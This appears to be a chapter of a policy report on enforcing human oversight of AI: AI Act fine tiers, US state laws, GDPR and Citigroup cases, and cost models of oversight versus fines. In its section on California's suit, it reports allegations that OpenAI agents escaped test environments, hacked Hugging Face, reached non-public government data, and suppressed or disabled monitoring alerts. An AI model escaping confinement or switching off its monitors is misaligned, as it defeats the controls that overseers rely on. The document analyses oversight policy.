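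Three cases chosen because they went badly cannot show how often oversight fails. Perez's much larger collection has the same problem, because no one knows what share of each kind of incident the database captured. If, hypothetically, it captured half of all incidents that nobody stopped but only one in twenty of those that somebody did, his 972 unstopped incidents would represent 1,944 real ones and his 241 stopped incidents would represent 4,820. People would then have stopped 71% of incidents, rather than the 20% in his collection.

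Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. The June alert at OpenAI seems decisive now, but judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many of those had been harmless. Stopping every evaluation that triggered an alert might have interrupted a great deal of useful work.

Organisations could supply much of the missing evidence by recording every serious alert, including those that led to a timely halt or proved false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will generate such records if staff follow it. If organisations also published the number of alerts, how many led to a pause and how long each pause took, outsiders could count the successes as well as the failures.

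## Penalties and the enforcement record

An authority that finds a stop function doesn't work can order the company to fix it and may also impose a fine. Whether this persuades companies to test their stop functions beforehand depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught.

### How a failed stop leads to a fine under the AI Act

Providers of high-risk systems can be fined for failing to meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement, Article 14, even though Article 99, which sets the maximum fines, does not mention it. Article 99 does list Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A provider whose stop function fails has therefore breached Article 16. Article 99 also lists the deployer's duties under Article 26, so a hospital that appointed an overseer who lacked permission to pause its hiring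 tool could itself be fined.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has three tiers of penalties. For large companies, the maximum penalty is the higher of two figures.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking the main duties of providers and deployers, including human oversight | €15 million | 3% |
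| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", except for prohibited AI. If the firm that makes the nurse-ranking tool has €8 million in turnover, its maximum fine for a faulty pause command is €240,000.

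The lower tier of fines for misleading information creates an incentive to lie to inspectors. Suppose a firm knows that its pause command fails and an inspector asks for the test results. If it tells the truth, it risks a €240,000 fine. If it lies and the inspector finds out, it risks another €80,000, or €320,000 in total. Based on these maximum fines alone, lying lowers the expected fine if it has more than a 25% chance of success. In practice, the difference between the two fines should be larger, because authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional and how far the firm cooperated.

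Authorities must also consider the harm done, any money the company saved through the breach, whether it was the one to report it, and its technical and organisational precautions. A provider with honest records of realistic tests could use them to argue for a lower fine even if the system later failed to shut down.

Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital might pay nothing for a breach that would cost a private hospital millions. States can also use warnings and other non-monetary measures.

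### Fines from Brussels

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, and refusing access for an evaluation. Unlike Article 99, Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small firms.

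A refusal of access would be easier to prove than an inadequate shutdown procedure. The list of grounds also supports Mondaq's view that a developer could not safely ignore the Commission's requests of August 2026.

For AI systems supervised by the AI Office, the amending regulation lets the Office impose the fines in Article 99 and daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million for each day it refused an inspection or ignored an order to repair a stop mechanism. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to reach €600 million, its maximum single fine.

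### State penalties in the United States

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish the required safety documents, makes certain false statements about risk, fails to report a critical incident or does not follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

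Neither law requires a developer to show that it can shut its model down. California could penalise a developer for skipping regular shutdown tests only if its framework had promised them. The penalties are also small for the companies concerned, while the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

### The record to December 2026

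No authority could yet have fined anyone under the AI Act for a failure of human oversight in a high-risk system, because Article 14 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. No fine for any other breach appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, which should reveal any that were not publicized.

The Act's newest ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. That day the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

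The cases closest to human oversight come from other areas of law:

| Type | Cases | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Two food-delivery companies in Italy; a financial company in Hamburg; Citigroup in the UK | Imposed, from €492,000 to about £61.6 million |
| Settlements | Knight Capital, over its runaway order router | $12 million, agreed in 2013 |
| Orders | The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew two models and later restored them |
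| Lawsuits | California and other states against OpenAI; patients against Cigna | No final judgment |
| Open inquiries | The US Federal Trade Commission; the European Commission | No finding of a breach |

### Fines over missing or weak human control

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has barred companies from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, except in limited cases. In most of those cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

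In 2021 Italy's data protection authority applied these rules to food delivery, fining Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored its riders and could exclude some of them from work, but the company had no proper procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or challenge a decision. That summer the authority also fined Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million, partly because it had not been open about how its software managed riders.

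In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, in a case that affected more than 35,000 riders. It again found that the company made automated decisions without adequate human intervention. The first fine had evidently not made the company fix the problem.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. The authority fined the company for not properly explaining the decisions to customers who asked, though people sometimes cite the case as a fine for missing human oversight. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

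On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. A pop-up had listed warnings about the order, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. No control blocked the whole order, and the bank's monitoring staff were slow to escalate alerts.

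In May 2024, two UK regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling. Of these fines, Citigroup's is the most informative about the quality of oversight, because the regulators examined what the trader saw and how the alert worked. The Italian authority only had to show that a procedure was missing or inadequate. None of the authorities in these cases measured how often human reviewers caught errors, and a company with an overseer who approves everything would be much harder to fine than one with no overseer.

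### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to the community at large.

The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack in July. The state's main allegations are that:

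- OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped (The Vanguard (2026));
- it told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*);
- its agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026));
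- it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents could do that, records showing no alerts would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

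OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. No court has tested any of the allegations.

Bonta's office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, so a trial could produce the first detailed public account.

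The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The June alert supports that claim, because staff found the agents' message board then and let the run continue. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sealed environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because the court could compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with the evaluations the monitors covered. A company can break consumer law by exaggerating its oversight even where no law requires oversight.

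California is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court instead counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million users, they would total $5 billion. The order could matter more than the money if it specified which evaluations OpenAI must monitor and who must be able to stop them.

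### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit* accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The case concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users, not OpenAI's ability to halt a model, but it will test whether a court would hold an executive personally responsible for ignoring such warnings.

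The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

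The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when cybersecurity tests they set up lead to real hacks. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company then breaks it.

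### When a fine costs less than oversight

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion is considering an oversight programme that costs €10 million a year. Its maximum fine for a faulty stop would be 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If the chance of having to pay that fine in a given year is 2%, the expected cost of doing nothing is

0.02 × €300 million = €6 million

A company that looked only at these figures would save €4 million a year by skipping the programme. The programme would save money only if the chance of a fine exceeded 3.3% or the fine exceeded €500 million. The calculation favours the programme by assuming that it removes all risk of a fine. If it only cut the chance from 2% to 0.5%, it would save €4.5 million in expected fines.

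The 2% combines several chances. In the earlier example, an authority with four technical inspectors could examine 32 of the 400 high-risk systems in its market each year, or 8%. Suppose an inspection reveals the faulty stop half the time and the authority then imposes the maximum fine half the time:

0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

Suppose the inspectors operate the stop themselves instead of reading the provider's test report, and find the fault 90% of the time. If they could still examine 32 systems a year, the chance of a fine would rise to 3.6% and its expected cost to €10.8 million. The programme would then be worth its cost, even with the same fine and the same number of inspectors.

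However, real fines are likely to fall well below the maximum. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost at the same 3.6% chance would be only about €1.1 million.

### What else a company stands to lose

A withdrawal order can cost more than a fine. If the company would lose €250 million in profit while its product was off the market, a 2% chance of both the fine and the withdrawal would have an expected cost of €11 million, slightly more than the programme. But the AI Act normally lets a company correct a fault before an authority withdraws the product. The threat of withdrawal therefore gives the company a strong reason to repair a shutdown mechanism after an inspection, but less reason to test it beforehand.

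Damage to a company's reputation depends on publicity. For example, a hospital choosing a hiring tool could see from the AI Office's published decisions that a supplier's shutdown function had failed. Reputation will matter less where customers have few alternatives.

Harm from a system deters a company only if the company bears it, as Knight Capital did. Fines therefore matter more for products such as hiring tools, where the harm falls on job applicants.

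Personal liability changes who bears the risk. A manager who cancels the €10 million programme may earn a bonus this year, while shareholders pay any fine several years later. The fines in Article 99 would normally fall on the company. National law could add penalties for executives, but these should apply to decisions the executives control, such as whether to fund drills. Otherwise the blame may fall on the operator, as it did after the Uber crash in Tempe.

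The calculation also treats companies as indifferent to risk. A small firm that a fine could bankrupt might spend far more than the fine's expected cost to avoid it, and many managers will obey the law without calculating anything. The calculation is most useful as a warning about large companies with profitable products and little chance of being caught.

### Penalties written into contracts

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) doubts that regulators can do much better at detection. He argues that they can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but this reveals little about whether the overseer could catch an error and override the system. He suggests relying instead on contracts in which a provider promises to pay a set sum if its oversight fails. A provider with weak oversight would find that promise expensive, so making it could show customers that the oversight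 is real.

The promised payment must be large enough to cover the customer's loss on average, within the provider's means, and enforceable in court. If a failure would cost the customer €1 million, but the customer could prove the provider's fault only half the time, the payment would have to be at least €2 million, twice the actual loss. English courts may enforce such a payment if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. American courts keep such payments closer to the loss, which would leave this customer undercompensated.

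Bauer adds that courts may not recognise working oversight as an interest worth protecting until customers visibly pay for it, and customers may not pay until courts will enforce the promise. He knows of no court that has ruled on the point. Insurers' withdrawal from generative AI risks in January 2026 also makes large promises less credible. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

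He is also too pessimistic about regulators. An inspector could measure an overseer's catch rate directly by requiring planted errors in live work. Contracts could use the same measurement, with a smaller payment due whenever the rate fell below an agreed level, so the customer would not have to wait for harm and then prove its cause. But contracts protect only the parties who sign them, and a rejected nurse, for example, has no contract with the software firm.

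### Whether heavy fines discourage disclosure

A company that finds a serious fault in its shutdown mechanism may save money by concealing it. In the example above, a concealed fault has a 2% chance of leading to a €300 million fine, so the expected cost is €6 million. Reporting it would have to reduce the fine by at least 98% to cost no more than concealment. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether the company reported the breach but guarantees no reduction, so the company can't know beforehand how much it would pay if it reported the fault.

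The California suit could have a similar effect. NPR reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a competitor might conclude that publishing less is safer. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her position is reasonable, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their systems in milder terms.

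The argument has limits. California accuses OpenAI of withholding information as well as losing control of its agents. OpenAI would also have faced questions even if it had published nothing, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. And excusing every fault a company discloses would give companies much less reason to prevent faults.

Making concealment riskier would encourage disclosure more than lowering every fine would. If employees' and customers' reports of hidden faults raised the chance of a €300 million fine from 2% to 10%, the expected cost of concealment would be €30 million, and a 90% discount for prompt disclosure would be enough to match it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

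Another option is to keep incident reports confidential. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Confidentiality protects a developer from embarrassment, though the reporting provisions include no immunity from penalties. Outsiders may also learn how many incidents occurred without learning whose shutdown procedure failed.
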